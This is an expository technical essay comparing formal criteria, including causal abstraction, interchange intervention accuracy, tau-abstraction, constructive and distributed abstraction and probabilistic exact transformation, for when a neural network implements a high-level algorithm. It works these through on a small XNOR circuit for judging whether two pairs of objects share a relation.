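# When does a neural network implement a high-level model? Formal and probabilistic criteria compared

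## Networks, high-level models and the claim that one implements the other

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for the words of a sentence, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Each layer's outputs are called its activations. A training procedure, rather than a person, normally sets the weights, sometimes billions of them, by adjusting them until the network's final outputs are good enough. So a researcher can read every number inside a trained network and still not know how it does its task.

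Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into procedures that a person can follow. Its results often take the form "this network implements that algorithm" or "this network implements that probabilistic model". The network is the low-level model, and the simpler procedure is the high-level model. Researchers have proposed several formal criteria for "implements". For each criterion, it matters whether an experiment could refute the claim, and what a test establishes about the network if several incompatible high-level models pass it.

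### Causal models and interventions

Most of the criteria start by describing both the network and the algorithm as causal models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that gives the variable's value from the values of other variables. A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies all the mechanisms at once. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, there is exactly one solution, which can be found by running the computation forward.

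Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether the relation in pair 1 (same or different) is also the relation in pair 2. Psychologists have used it as a test of abstract thought in infants and animals. An obvious high-level model is a circuit of XNOR gates, where an XNOR gate gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they are not. With inputs A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, the mechanisms are:

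B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)

B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)

C = XNOR(B1, B2)

C = 1 means "same". An intervention overrides one of these mechanisms, most simply by fixing a variable's value. For example, if B2 is fixed at 1, it no longer depends on A3 and A4, and C equals B1. More elaborate interventions replace one function with another, such as an XNOR gate with an AND gate.

A network becomes a causal model in the same way. Its variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and the non-linear functions. The network in the example has four inputs, x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Its non-linear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first layer computes:

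h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

At most one of h1 and h2 can be above zero, so their sum is the distance a = |x1 − x2|. In the same way h3 + h4 is b = |x3 − x4|. The second layer holds ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and from these the last step computes:

output = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of 0 means "same" and anything above 0 means "different". If both pairs match, a and b are 0 and so is the output. If neither pair matches, a and b are both 1, the bracket equals −1.98, and ReLU turns it into 0. If only one pair matches, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If the 0.99 were 1, the bracket could never rise above zero, and the network would output 0, meaning "same", for every input.

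Once the input is fixed, this network is deterministic. So is a language model as usually described. It outputs a list of probabilities for the next word, which is a fixed function of the input text, and chance enters only if a program then draws a word from the list. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) takes the most probable output as the network's answer. Probability also enters in two other ways. The first is the input distribution, which is the probability distribution over the inputs used to test the claim. The second is the high-level model, which may be stochastic, with mechanisms that give probabilities for a variable's values where the circuit gives a single value. Much of the theory, including both of the works on causal abstraction just named, is limited to deterministic models.

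### Why matching answers and readable information fall short

A network and a high-level model that give the same output on every input can still compute it in many different ways. On inputs of 0 and 1, the circuit above gives C = 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even, so the grouping of the inputs doesn't affect the answer. A regrouped circuit with D1 = XNOR(A1, A3), D2 = XNOR(A2, A4) and C = XNOR(D1, D2) agrees with the first circuit, and with the network, on all 16 inputs, even though it never compares the members of the first circuit's pairs with each other.

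Researchers usually look for intermediate results inside a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property, but the network may not use it. In the example, h1 is above zero if x1 is the larger of the first pair and h2 is above zero if x2 is, so a probe could predict perfectly which is larger. But the second layer uses only the sum of h1 and h2, so exchanging their values changes nothing later in the network.

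This happens in trained networks too. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied a version of the language model BERT that judges how two sentences are logically related. One step towards the answer is working out the relation between the sentences' object phrases ("some bread", "no bread"). The researchers could decode that relation with probes at nearly every location they examined. But when they swapped activations between inputs, they found that only a few locations held it in a form that affected the answer.

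*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the features a probe relies on also affect the model's answers. The researchers used a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They decomposed the activations into thousands of candidate features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the size of the group. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On statements that had not been used to choose the features, the difference between the first two groups was smaller, 12% against 8.5%, so the features that mattered mainly to the probe did have some effect on the answers.

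*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six Pythia language models through training and found that a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint on. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. This is weaker evidence because it rests on one kind of push at one place, and a network may well use the variable along a different direction from the one the probe finds. A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the property itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, and notes that a flexible enough probe can exploit noise.

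### Matching under intervention

An algorithm has steps as well as inputs and outputs, and each step affects later ones, so a claim about the algorithm has consequences for what would happen if a step came out differently. Interventions test those consequences directly, which is why researchers usually reserve "implements" for agreement under intervention. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe current usage this way, though they argue that such agreement is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network. Geiger and colleagues, from whom the circuit comes, treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, and they acknowledge that some philosophers, including Piccinini, reject that view.

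The standard experiment is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs both the network and the high-level model on one input, the base, but replaces part of each one's state with the value that part takes on a second input, the source. The parts replaced are those that are supposed to correspond. The researcher then compares the two outputs.

In the example, we let B1 correspond to the first pair's hidden units, h1 and h2. On the base input (0,0,0,1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so a = 0, b = 1 and the network outputs 0.01, "different". On the source input (1,0,0,0), h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. Copying those two values into the run on the base, with h3 and h4 unchanged, gives a = 1 and b = 1, and the output falls to 0, "same". In the circuit, B1 is 0 on the source and B2 is 0 on the base, and XNOR(0, 0) = 1, which also means "same". The network and the circuit therefore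 agree after the intervention, and both would answer "different" on the base without it.

The regrouped circuit fails a test of this kind. Suppose the base is (0,0,0,0) and the source is (1,1,0,0). Every hidden unit in the network is 0 on both inputs, so copying any hidden units from the source run to the base run leaves the answer as "same". In the regrouped circuit, D1 is 1 on the base and 0 on the source, so replacing its base value with its source value changes C to XNOR(0, 1) = 0, or "different". This single experiment refutes the claim that some set of hidden units in this network plays the role of D1, even though the regrouped circuit gets every ordinary input right.

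### Interchange intervention accuracy

Few trained networks pass every such test, so researchers report a score. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For one high-level variable V, a matching group of units G and n possible inputs:

IIA = (1/n²) × the number of pairs (base, source) for which the network's output, with G taken from the source, equals the high-level model's output, with V taken from the source

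*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines IIA this way over all ordered pairs of inputs, and uses a random sample when there are too many pairs to run. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, so only pairs of different inputs provide extra information.

The 16 inputs of the example give 256 pairs for B1. The original circuit scores 100%, because after a swap the network's answer depends only on a from the source and b from the base, and it is right for all four combinations. If D1 of the regrouped circuit is matched to the same two units, the network and circuit agree only when A2 and A3 are equal in both inputs or unequal in both. This holds for half the pairs, so the score is 50%, which is chance level.

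Intermediate scores need careful interpretation. The same 2021 paper describes a toy network for logical AND that is right on all four inputs but has an IIA of 81.25%. The high-level model copies each input into an intermediate variable and joins the two copies with AND. There are 32 interventions on the two variables, and the network gets 26 right. But the correct answer is "false" in 24 of the 32, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. Of the eight cases where the answer should be "true", the toy network gets only two right, and in both the base and the source are the same input. By this comparison, 81.25% is close to a complete failure. One training step on a mismatched case raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's ordinary answers.

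### What a claim has to specify

A claim that a network implements a circuit must specify the high-level model, including its intermediate variables, and a mapping between the network and that model. In the example, the mapping matches B1 to h1 and h2, and assigns B1 the value 1 when the two units are equal. It treats B2 the same way, and assigns C the value 1 when the output is 0. The next section defines the formal conditions on such mappings, including exact transformation and constructive abstraction. Some conditions are needed because philosophers have argued, in what are called triviality arguments, that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if the mapping is loose enough.

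The claim also needs a set of interventions, which the general theory does not supply, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Whether the claim holds can depend on which set is chosen. If we run the example network on (0,0,0,0) and set h1 and h2 both to 1, we get a state that no input produces. Under the mapping, equal units represent a matching pair, so the circuit's answer is "same". But the network adds the two units, gets a = 2 and outputs 0.02, which means "different". Interchange interventions never test this case because they only use values that some input produces. The mix of interchange interventions also matters. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) considers tests that swap each part of the high-level state with some probability p, and treats p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 as different claims, the second much more severe.

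Whether the claim holds also depends on the input distribution. The example network makes no errors on 0s and 1s, but its inputs can be any real numbers. In the input (200, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches, so the right answer is "same". But a = 200 and b = 1, so the network outputs 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which means "different". The network is wrong whenever neither pair matches and one difference is more than 199 times the other. These errors count against the claim only if the claim covers such inputs.

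The last thing to specify is a tolerance for mismatch. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) acknowledges that networks trained on complex tasks are unlikely to match any high-level model perfectly. In their general theory, Geiger and colleagues ask for a measure of similarity between states, a statistic that summarises similarity over the interventions, and a cutoff. IIA uses the average, while other definitions use the worst case. With a cutoff of 80%, the AND network passes on average but fails on its worst pair.

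## Criteria that map network states to model states by a function

Most formal definitions of "implements" start from a function, written τ (tau), that translates states of the low-level model into states of the high-level model. A state gives a value to every variable, so a state of the example network is thirteen numbers (four inputs, eight hidden units and an output). The function τ turns these numbers into values for A1 to A4, B1, B2 and C. The definitions differ in how freely a researcher may choose τ and in which interventions must have matching effects in the two models.

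### Exact transformation

The loosest definition pairs the state map τ with an intervention map ω (omega), which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. Let L be the low-level model, H the high-level model and L_i the low-level model after intervention i. Run(L_i) is the state that L_i reaches when its computation runs forward. H is an exact transformation of L if

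τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first, carries it out on the high-level model and runs that. Both routes have to end in the same state.

The previous section's swap fixes h1 at 1 and h2 at 0, and the network's final state then translates into B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1. If we instead translate the intervention, it becomes "fix B1 at 0", and running the circuit with that intervention gives the same three values. The two states therefore agree on the intermediate variables as well as the answer.

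Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformation in 2017 for probabilistic models. The deterministic form comes from *Causal Abstraction*, where Geiger and colleagues also require that τ reach every high-level state and ω every high-level intervention under consideration. ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one intervention fixes at least the variables that another fixes, and to the same values, the same must hold for their translations. The equation must hold for every input the claim covers. A researcher can treat the input as another intervention or, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* does, give inputs their own translation map.

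These requirements can still be very easy to satisfy. If the input never changes and the only intervention is to do nothing, the equation has a single case, and any τ that maps the low-level model's one resulting state to the high-level model's satisfies it. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, use a case like this to show that two models with nothing in common can be exact transformations of each other.

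Their next example is more troubling because it uses real interventions. In one model, X1 copies an outside signal and X2 copies X1. In the other, X1 and X2 copy two separate signals, so neither affects the other. The allowed interventions are "fix X1 at 0" and "fix X1 at 1" in the first model, and "fix both at 0" and "fix both at 1" in the second. In either model, fixing at 0 makes both variables 0, and fixing at 1 makes both 1. So if τ leaves states unchanged and ω pairs "fix X1 at 0" with "fix both at 0", and likewise for 1, each model is an exact transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 in only one of them. This is possible because the definition lets the researcher choose ω separately from τ, although one would expect ω to change nothing when τ changes nothing.

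### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to let τ determine ω. Take a low-level intervention and collect all the states compatible with it, meaning all the states in which the fixed variables have their fixed values. The other variables can have any values, even combinations that the mechanisms would never produce. Translate each of these states with τ. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention, then that is the translation:

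ω(i) = j if τ(all low-level states compatible with i) = all high-level states compatible with j

In the example, fixing h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 leaves the inputs, the other hidden units and the output free. The network states that remain possible translate into exactly the circuit states with B1 = 0, so the intervention translates into "fix B1 at 0".

At most one high-level intervention can match in this way, and sometimes none does. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level model keeps only each group's number of yes votes. If we fix voter 3's vote at yes, the first group's total can be anything from 1 to 33, but not 0. The total is then neither fixed at one value nor free to take all its values, so no high-level intervention matches and ω is undefined. Fixing all 33 votes in the group does have a translation. So ω is often a partial function,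 which is acceptable because "voter 3 votes yes" has no counterpart in a model of group totals. But an intervention without a translation can't count against the claim, so a τ that leaves many interventions untranslated also leaves the claim untested on them.

A high-level model is a τ-abstraction of a low-level one if τ reaches every high-level state, the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones, and the equation holds for all of these interventions under every setting of the outside signals. A second function translates those settings, and it must also reach every high-level setting. The pair X1 and X2 now fails because, with a τ that changes nothing, "fix X1 at 0" translates into itself, and the second model does not allow that intervention.

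Requiring τ to reach every high-level state rules out another trick. One could add to any model a switch that feeds into all its variables, so that the mechanisms work as before when the switch is at 1 and do something arbitrary when it is at 0. If τ only maps to states with the switch at 1, no test covers the arbitrary behavior. A τ that reaches every state must also reach those with the switch at 0, where that behavior would be tested.

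### Allowing every high-level intervention

With a τ-abstraction, the researcher still chooses the interventions. Strong τ-abstraction removes this choice by requiring that every intervention on the high-level model have a low-level counterpart and that the equation hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation.

A sensible high-level model can easily fall short of this. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a 100-by-100 grid of black or white pixels and a high-level model that records how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. Therefore, no setting of the pixels fixes the upper count at 5,000 while leaving the left count free to be anything from 0 to 5,000. The model is a τ-abstraction if the researcher only sets the two counts together, but it isn't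 a strong τ-abstraction.

Another of their examples concerns an object's energy. The low-level variables are velocity v, height h and mass m, none of which affects the others, and the high-level variables are kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh. If an intervention fixes only the mass, at any value above zero, v and h can still vary and every combination of energies is still possible, so the rule for ω translates the intervention into "do nothing". But changing the mass of a moving object changes its energy, so the equation fails. The only way to keep the τ-abstraction is to forbid interventions on mass alone.

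The example network has the same problem if τ sets B1 to 1 whenever h1 and h2 are equal. An intervention that fixes h1 at 1 and leaves h2 free still allows the units to be equal or unequal, so the rule again gives "do nothing". But on the input (0,0,0,0), this intervention changes h1 from 0 to 1 while h2 stays at 0, so B1 changes from 1 to 0. Strictly applied, strong τ-abstraction therefore rejects this network, even though somebody built it by hand to implement the circuit.

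### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction also requires τ to compute each high-level variable from its own group of low-level variables, with a separate function for each group and no overlap between groups. The map τ ignores low-level variables that belong to no group. The two pixel counts violate this condition because they share pixels.

Beckers and Halpern define a constructive abstraction as a strong τ-abstraction whose τ has this shape. They conjectured, but did not prove, that under minor technical conditions every strong τ-abstraction has a τ of this shape. They also expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful of their definitions in practice.

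Geiger and colleagues, in the paper that the circuit comes from, relax the definition in two ways that matter for neural networks. First, only interventions that fix whole groups count, which removes the difficulty with fixing h1 alone. Second, the function for each group may be partial, whereas Beckers and Halpern require a value for every possible state of the group. The example needs the second relaxation too because, as the previous section showed, fixing h1 and h2 both at 1 produces "different" where the circuit gives "same". No input of 0s and 1s produces those values of h1 and h2, so a partial function can leave them out.

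The proof that the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network, for inputs of 0 and 1, is then short. Match each A to the corresponding x, B1 to {h1, h2}, B2 to {h3, h4} and C to the output. Leave the second hidden layer over. The component functions are:

B1 = 1 if (h1, h2) = (0,0), B1 = 0 if (h1, h2) = (1,0) or (0,1), and otherwise undefined

B2: the same, with h3 and h4

C = 1 if the output is 0, and C = 0 if it is above 0

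There are 16 inputs, and the researcher can leave each of the two pairs of hidden units alone or fix it at one of three values, which makes 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 cases. It is enough to check each mechanism separately, without going through every case.

If the intervention fixes h1 and h2, then ω fixes B1 at the translation of those values, so the two models agree on B1 by construction. If it doesn't, the network computes h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1). These are both 0 if x1 = x2, and otherwise one is 1 and the other 0. The translation is therefore XNOR(x1, x2), which is what the circuit computes for B1. The argument for B2 is identical.

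Only C remains to be checked. The output depends on the hidden units only through the sums a = h1 + h2 and b = h3 + h4. Whether these values come from the input or from an intervention, a is 0 exactly when B1 is 1, and a is 1 exactly when B1 is 0. The same holds for b and B2. If a = b, the output is 0, and if a ≠ b, it is 0.01. So C = 1 exactly when B1 = B2, which is what the circuit's last XNOR gate computes. An intervention that fixes the output overrides C in both models. The two routes therefore agree in every case, which completes the proof.

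In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues work through a similar but larger network, whose objects are three shapes, each encoded by a pair of numbers. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, 3⁸ = 6,561 interventions that swap in one intermediate variable's value from another input, and 3¹² = 531,441 that swap in both variables' values, each from a different input. They provide code that checks the abstraction.

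They also prove that any mapping of this kind breaks down into three operations. One drops variables, here the second hidden layer. Another merges variables, so that h1 and h2 become a single variable whose values are pairs. The last merges values, here (1,0) and (0,1), which both become 0. Values can be safely merged only if they have the same effect on the rest of the network. If the mapping had merged (0,0) with (1,0), the high-level model could no longer predict the output.

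A convenient way to build the component functions from swaps alone is to run the network and the high-level model on the same input and map the group's values to the high-level variable's value. If two inputs give the group the same values but the high-level variable different ones, no such function exists and the claim is false. This happens with the regrouped circuit, where the two inputs that refuted it in the previous section give h1 and h2 the same values but D1 different ones. Two ordinary runs, without any swap, are therefore enough to show that D1 is not a function of h1 and h2.

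### Where the proof breaks for real-valued inputs

The proof used the fact that a and b are always 0 or 1. Let the inputs be any real numbers, and suppose that both pairs differ, with a larger than b and b above zero. The right answer is "same". But the network's output rises above 0, meaning "different", when

a − b > 0.99(a + b), or 0.01a > 1.99b, or a > 199b

This is the source of the figure of 199 in the previous section. The input given there, a = 200 and b = 1, refutes the claim that the circuit is an abstraction of the network for all real inputs. Replacing 0.99 with a number closer to 1 only raises the limit; with 0.999 it is 1,999.

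Reading the hidden units differently, so that B1 means something other than "the first pair matches", would not help, because an XNOR gate on two yes-or-no values, one computed from a and the other from b, cannot express the relation "within a factor of 199". Let B1 be any yes-or-no function of a, and B2 any yes-or-no function of b. The network answers "same" for a = 1 and b = 20, for a = 200 and b = 20, and for a = b = 1. For the gate to agree, B1 at 1 and B1 at 200 must both equal B2 at 20, and B1 at 1 must equal B2 at 1. Then B1 at 200 equals B2 at 1, so the gate gives "same" for a = 200 and b = 1, where the network gives "different".

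The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* raises a related concern about the definitions themselves. It describes a low-level model with two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1, and a high-level model that counts as a valid abstraction on those inputs. The high-level model fails once the inputs can differ. On the input (1,0), it predicts the state (0,0,0), but the low-level model's state maps to (0,1,1).

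One can object that the abstraction is valid as long as the inputs are always equal. The post answers that interpretability aims to explain how a system computes its answers, partly to predict what it will do in other situations, and that the definition has accepted a wrong explanation. Both the objection and the answer seem right. The claim about equal inputs is true but weaker than a reader would assume. A claim that also covered unequal inputs would be stronger and easier to refute.

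### Changing coordinates before matching

Trained networks seldom keep each high-level variable in its own set of units. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates the problem with a small model of logical AND. Two inputs, X1 and X2, feed two hidden units that hold the same information rotated by 20 degrees:

Y1 = 0.94·X1 + 0.34·X2, Y2 = −0.34·X1 + 0.94·X2

The output undoes the rotation, adds the two results and gives "true" if the sum is 2. Suppose a researcher matches X1 to Y1 and tests this with a swap from the source (1,1) to the base (0,1). Replacing X1 with 1 should turn the base into (1,1) and the answer into "true". Instead, Y1 becomes 1.28, Y2 stays at 0.94, and the sum after undoing the rotation is about 2.2, so the answer is "false".

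If the researcher first rotates the hidden state back, its coordinates are X1 and X2. Replacing the first coordinate with the source's value and rotating forward again gives exactly the hidden state of (1,1), so the network outputs "true". This is a distributed interchange intervention, which changes the coordinate system, replaces some coordinates with the source's values, and changes back before the network continues.

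Such a change of coordinates is an example of a translation, which is an invertible relabelling of the states. Geiger and colleagues prove that a translation always yields an exact transformation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* examined networks that needed a translation on the task of comparing two pairs. The researchers failed to match B1 and B2 to separate sets of units, but succeeded after rotating the activations of a hidden layer.

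A rotation is a mild translation. To show how far the idea can stretch, Geiger and colleagues introduce a rival circuit, M*, which computes the whole answer in one go. With the intermediate variables named E1 and E2, its mechanisms are:

E1 = XNOR(A1, A2)

E2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))

C = E2

No variable in M* takes E1 as an input, so changing E1 does not affect the answer. In the original circuit, B1 and B2 both affect the answer, so neither can be matched to E1, and the original circuit is not a constructive abstraction of M*. We can, however, relabel the states by setting B1 = E1 and B2 = XNOR(E1, E2). Applying XNOR twice with the same bit cancels that bit, because XNOR(p, XNOR(p, q)) = q for any p and q, so B2 = XNOR(A3, A4). The relabelling has an inverse, because E1 = B1 and E2 = XNOR(B1, B2). Since C copies E2, C = XNOR(B1, B2). Under the new labels, M* is the original circuit.

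The drawback of M* is that the right way to intervene on it depends on the mechanisms already in place. Fixing B1 at 0 must leave B2 computing XNOR(A3, A4), so in M* the researcher has to fix E1 at 0 and also replace the mechanism of E2 with XNOR(0, XNOR(A3, A4)), which is 1 exactly when A3 and A4 differ. On the input (1,1,1,1), this changes the answer from 1 to 0, as in the original circuit. But if the researcher has already fixed B2 at 1, E2 has to become the constant XNOR(0, 1) = 0.

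Geiger and colleagues define an interventional as an operation that takes old mechanisms and returns new ones. They require sets of interventionals to behave like ordinary interventions, so that the order of two operations on different variables makes no difference and a second operation on the same variable overrides the first. Interventionals that come from a translation always meet this requirement.

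Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that M* implements the original circuit in a minimal sense, since the interventionals give a researcher complete control over M* in the circuit's terms. They also grant that if an agent had M* inside it, one might not want to cite the original circuit to explain how the agent solved the task. Their definition of implementation therefore refers to a class of permitted translations. The class of linear translations, for example, would exclude the relabelling of M*, because XNOR is not a linear function of two bits.

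The relabelling also works in reverse. If interventions on M* are limited to those that correspond to fixing A1 to A4, B1, B2 or C, then M* is an exact transformation of the example network on inputs of 0 and 1, just as the original circuit is. Two circuits with different internal steps therefore meet this criterion for the same network, but constructive abstraction can distinguish them. If E1 matches h1 and h2, fixing it should never change the answer, but the swap from (1,0,0,0) into (0,0,0,1) changes the network's answer from "different" to "same".

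### Distributed abstraction and the version that researchers test

Sutter and colleagues define abstraction for neural networks by translating first and grouping afterwards. An alignment map φ (phi) applies an invertible function to the activations of each layer, giving as many new coordinates as the layer has units. Each high-level variable has its own group of these coordinates and a function that computes the variable's value from them. The high-level model is a distributed abstraction of the network if it is a strong τ-abstraction for a τ of this form. They also require τ to leave the inputs unchanged and to take the network's most probable output as its answer, so the model must also match the network's ordinary answers.

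Distributed abstraction still requires every high-level intervention to have a counterpart, and it also covers interventions that fix coordinates at values no input would produce. If φ leaves the example network's activations unchanged, the state h1 = h2 = 1 counts as a test, and the usual reading of B1 fails it.

Testing all such states in a real network is hardly possible, so researchers use a weaker version. An input-restricted distributed abstraction only has to hold for interventions whose values come from an actual run. That run may use another input or already include a swap of this kind. This restriction rules out h1 = h2 = 1 and leaves exactly the cases in the proof above, so the circuit is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the example network on inputs of 0 and 1.

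In practice, researchers run an even weaker test. They sample swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which compares only the final outputs, whereas exact transformation requires the whole translated state to match. If one intermediate variable feeds another, swapping the first could leave the second with the wrong value without changing the final output, and the test would miss the error.

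What a failed test shows also depends on whether φ is fixed. For a particular φ, one swap with the wrong result refutes the claim of an exact match. But "this network implements that algorithm" normally means that some suitable φ exists. Researchers usually look for one by training it, and if they don't find one, the search may just have been poor. If φ can be any invertible function, the claim that a suitable one exists is almost impossible to refute, since Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, one exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task.

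The table gives constructive abstraction in the relaxed form that Geiger and colleagues use.

| Definition | Permitted mappings | Permitted interventions | A result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Any τ that reaches every high-level state, with a separately chosen ω that preserves order | Any set that the researcher picks | One of these interventions after which the translated low-level state differs from the high-level state |
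| τ-abstraction | Any τ that reaches every high-level state; τ determines ω | Any set that the researcher picks, if each member has a translation | A mismatch of states, or a permitted high-level intervention that translates none of the permitted low-level ones |
| Strong τ-abstraction | As for τ-abstraction | Every high-level intervention, and every low-level one with a translation | A mismatch of states, or a high-level intervention without a counterpart, such as fixing only one of two overlapping pixel counts |
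| Constructive abstraction | A separate function, possibly partial, for each of several non-overlapping groups of units | Fixing whole groups at values that the functions cover | A mismatch of states, or two inputs that give a group the same values but its high-level variable different ones |
| Distributed abstraction | An invertible φ on each layer, then a separate function for each non-overlapping group of new coordinates | Every high-level intervention, and every fixing of new coordinates with a translation, including values that no input produces | For a stated φ, one mismatch, even in a state that no input produces |
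| Input-restricted distributed abstraction | As for distributed abstraction | Fixing groups of new coordinates at values from a run on some input, with or without earlier swaps | For a stated φ, one swap after which the network's answer differs from the model's |

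## Criteria that compare probability distributions under intervention

The criteria in the previous section translate one network state at a time and compare it with one high-level state. This only works if the high-level model reaches a definite state on each input. A stochastic model, such as "the answer is 'same' with probability 0.9", gives only probabilities, so the researcher has to compare how often the network and the high-level model reach each translated state over the input distribution. These two distributions should still match after an intervention changes them.

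### Exact transformation with probabilities

Exact transformation was originally a criterion of this kind. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, work with models in which some variables, the background variables, get their values from outside according to a probability distribution. For a neural network, the background variables are the inputs and their distribution is the input distribution. Running the low-level model L under an intervention i then gives a distribution over states, P_L^i. If we translate each state with τ and add up the probabilities of states with the same translation, we get a distribution over high-level states, τ(P_L^i), called the pushforward. H is an exact transformation of L if

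τ(P_L^i) = P_H^ω(i)

for every permitted intervention i.

One of their examples replaces groups of variables with averages. Suppose two causes, W1 and W2, have an effect Z = 3·W1 + 3·W2 + noise, where the noise has mean zero. The high-level model keeps only the mean of the causes, M, and has Z = 6·M + noise. Fixing (W1, W2) at (2,0) or at (1,1) corresponds to fixing M at 1, and Z has the same distribution in both cases, centred on 6. But if Z were 3·W1 + 5·W2 + noise, the first intervention would centre Z on 6 and the second on 8, and no model that contains only the mean of the causes could match both. In general, with n causes and m effects, averaging works if every cause contributes the same total amount a to the effects, and the slope relating the two averages is then an/m. (The theorem as printed leaves out the n, which Beckers and Halpern include.) Averaging also works only if the permitted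 interventions fix all the causes together.

Medical researchers had the same problem with cholesterol. They once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it increased the disease and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that the total includes both LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects.

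They also require ω to preserve order, which matching distributions alone would not ensure. Suppose X1 is always 1, X2 is random, and the high-level variable Y1 is their sum. Fixing X2 at 0 makes the sum 1, and then fixing X1 at 0 as well makes it 0. We could translate the first intervention into "fix Y1 at 1" and the combined one into "fix Y1 at 0", and all the distributions would match. But the second step adds to the first in the low-level model and has to undo it in the high-level model, so an experimenter who reasoned with the high-level model would wrongly conclude that the two steps conflict.

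### Models that agree in distribution but not in mechanism

Two models can agree on all of these distributions and still work differently. In the low-level model, let X be 0 or 1, let U be a fair coin flip in the background, and let Y = X XOR U, which is 1 if X and U differ. In the high-level model, Y is a fair coin flip that does not depend on X. The maps τ and ω leave X and Y unchanged.

In the low-level model, Y equals U if we fix X at 0 and the opposite of U if we fix X at 1. Either way, Y is 1 with probability 1/2, as it is in the high-level model. With no intervention, X and Y are independent in both models, and fixing Y has no effect on X in either. So all the interventional distributions agree, and the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one. Yet if U stays the same, changing X always flips Y in the low-level model and never does in the high-level model.

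The network that compares two pairs of objects behaves this way. If its 16 inputs are equally likely, the first pair matches half the time, whether or not the second pair does. A high-level model could keep only B2 (whether the second pair matches) and the answer C, with C a fair coin flip independent of B2. This model agrees with the network in distribution, whether we leave the second pair's hidden units alone or fix them at values that some input produces. But it wrongly implies that the network's answer doesn't depend on the second pair. On any single input, switching that pair's units from "match" to "no match" changes the answer.

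The agreement depends on the coin being fair. Suppose U is 1 with probability 0.9, meaning that the first pair differs on 90% of the network's inputs. Then Y is 1 with probability 0.9 if we fix X at 0, and with probability 0.1 if we fix X at 1. A model in which Y does not depend on X gives the same probability in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.4 in one of them.

Beckers and Halpern therefore require agreement under every distribution of the background variables. H is a uniform transformation of L if, for each distribution of L's background variables, some distribution of H's background variables makes H an exact transformation of L. The fair-coin model fails this test because, if U is 0 with certainty, then Y = X, and no choice of probabilities for the high-level coin can make Y always equal X.

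They also prove that this requirement amounts to comparing the models one background setting at a time. If all the probability is on a single setting u of L's background variables, L ends in one definite state under each intervention, so H must end in the translation of that state with certainty. If H has finitely many background settings, any of them with positive probability can serve as the translation of u. Choosing one for every u gives a function from low-level settings to high-level ones, and the two models' states match in every setting. Conversely, if the states match in every setting, the distributions match however likely each setting is.

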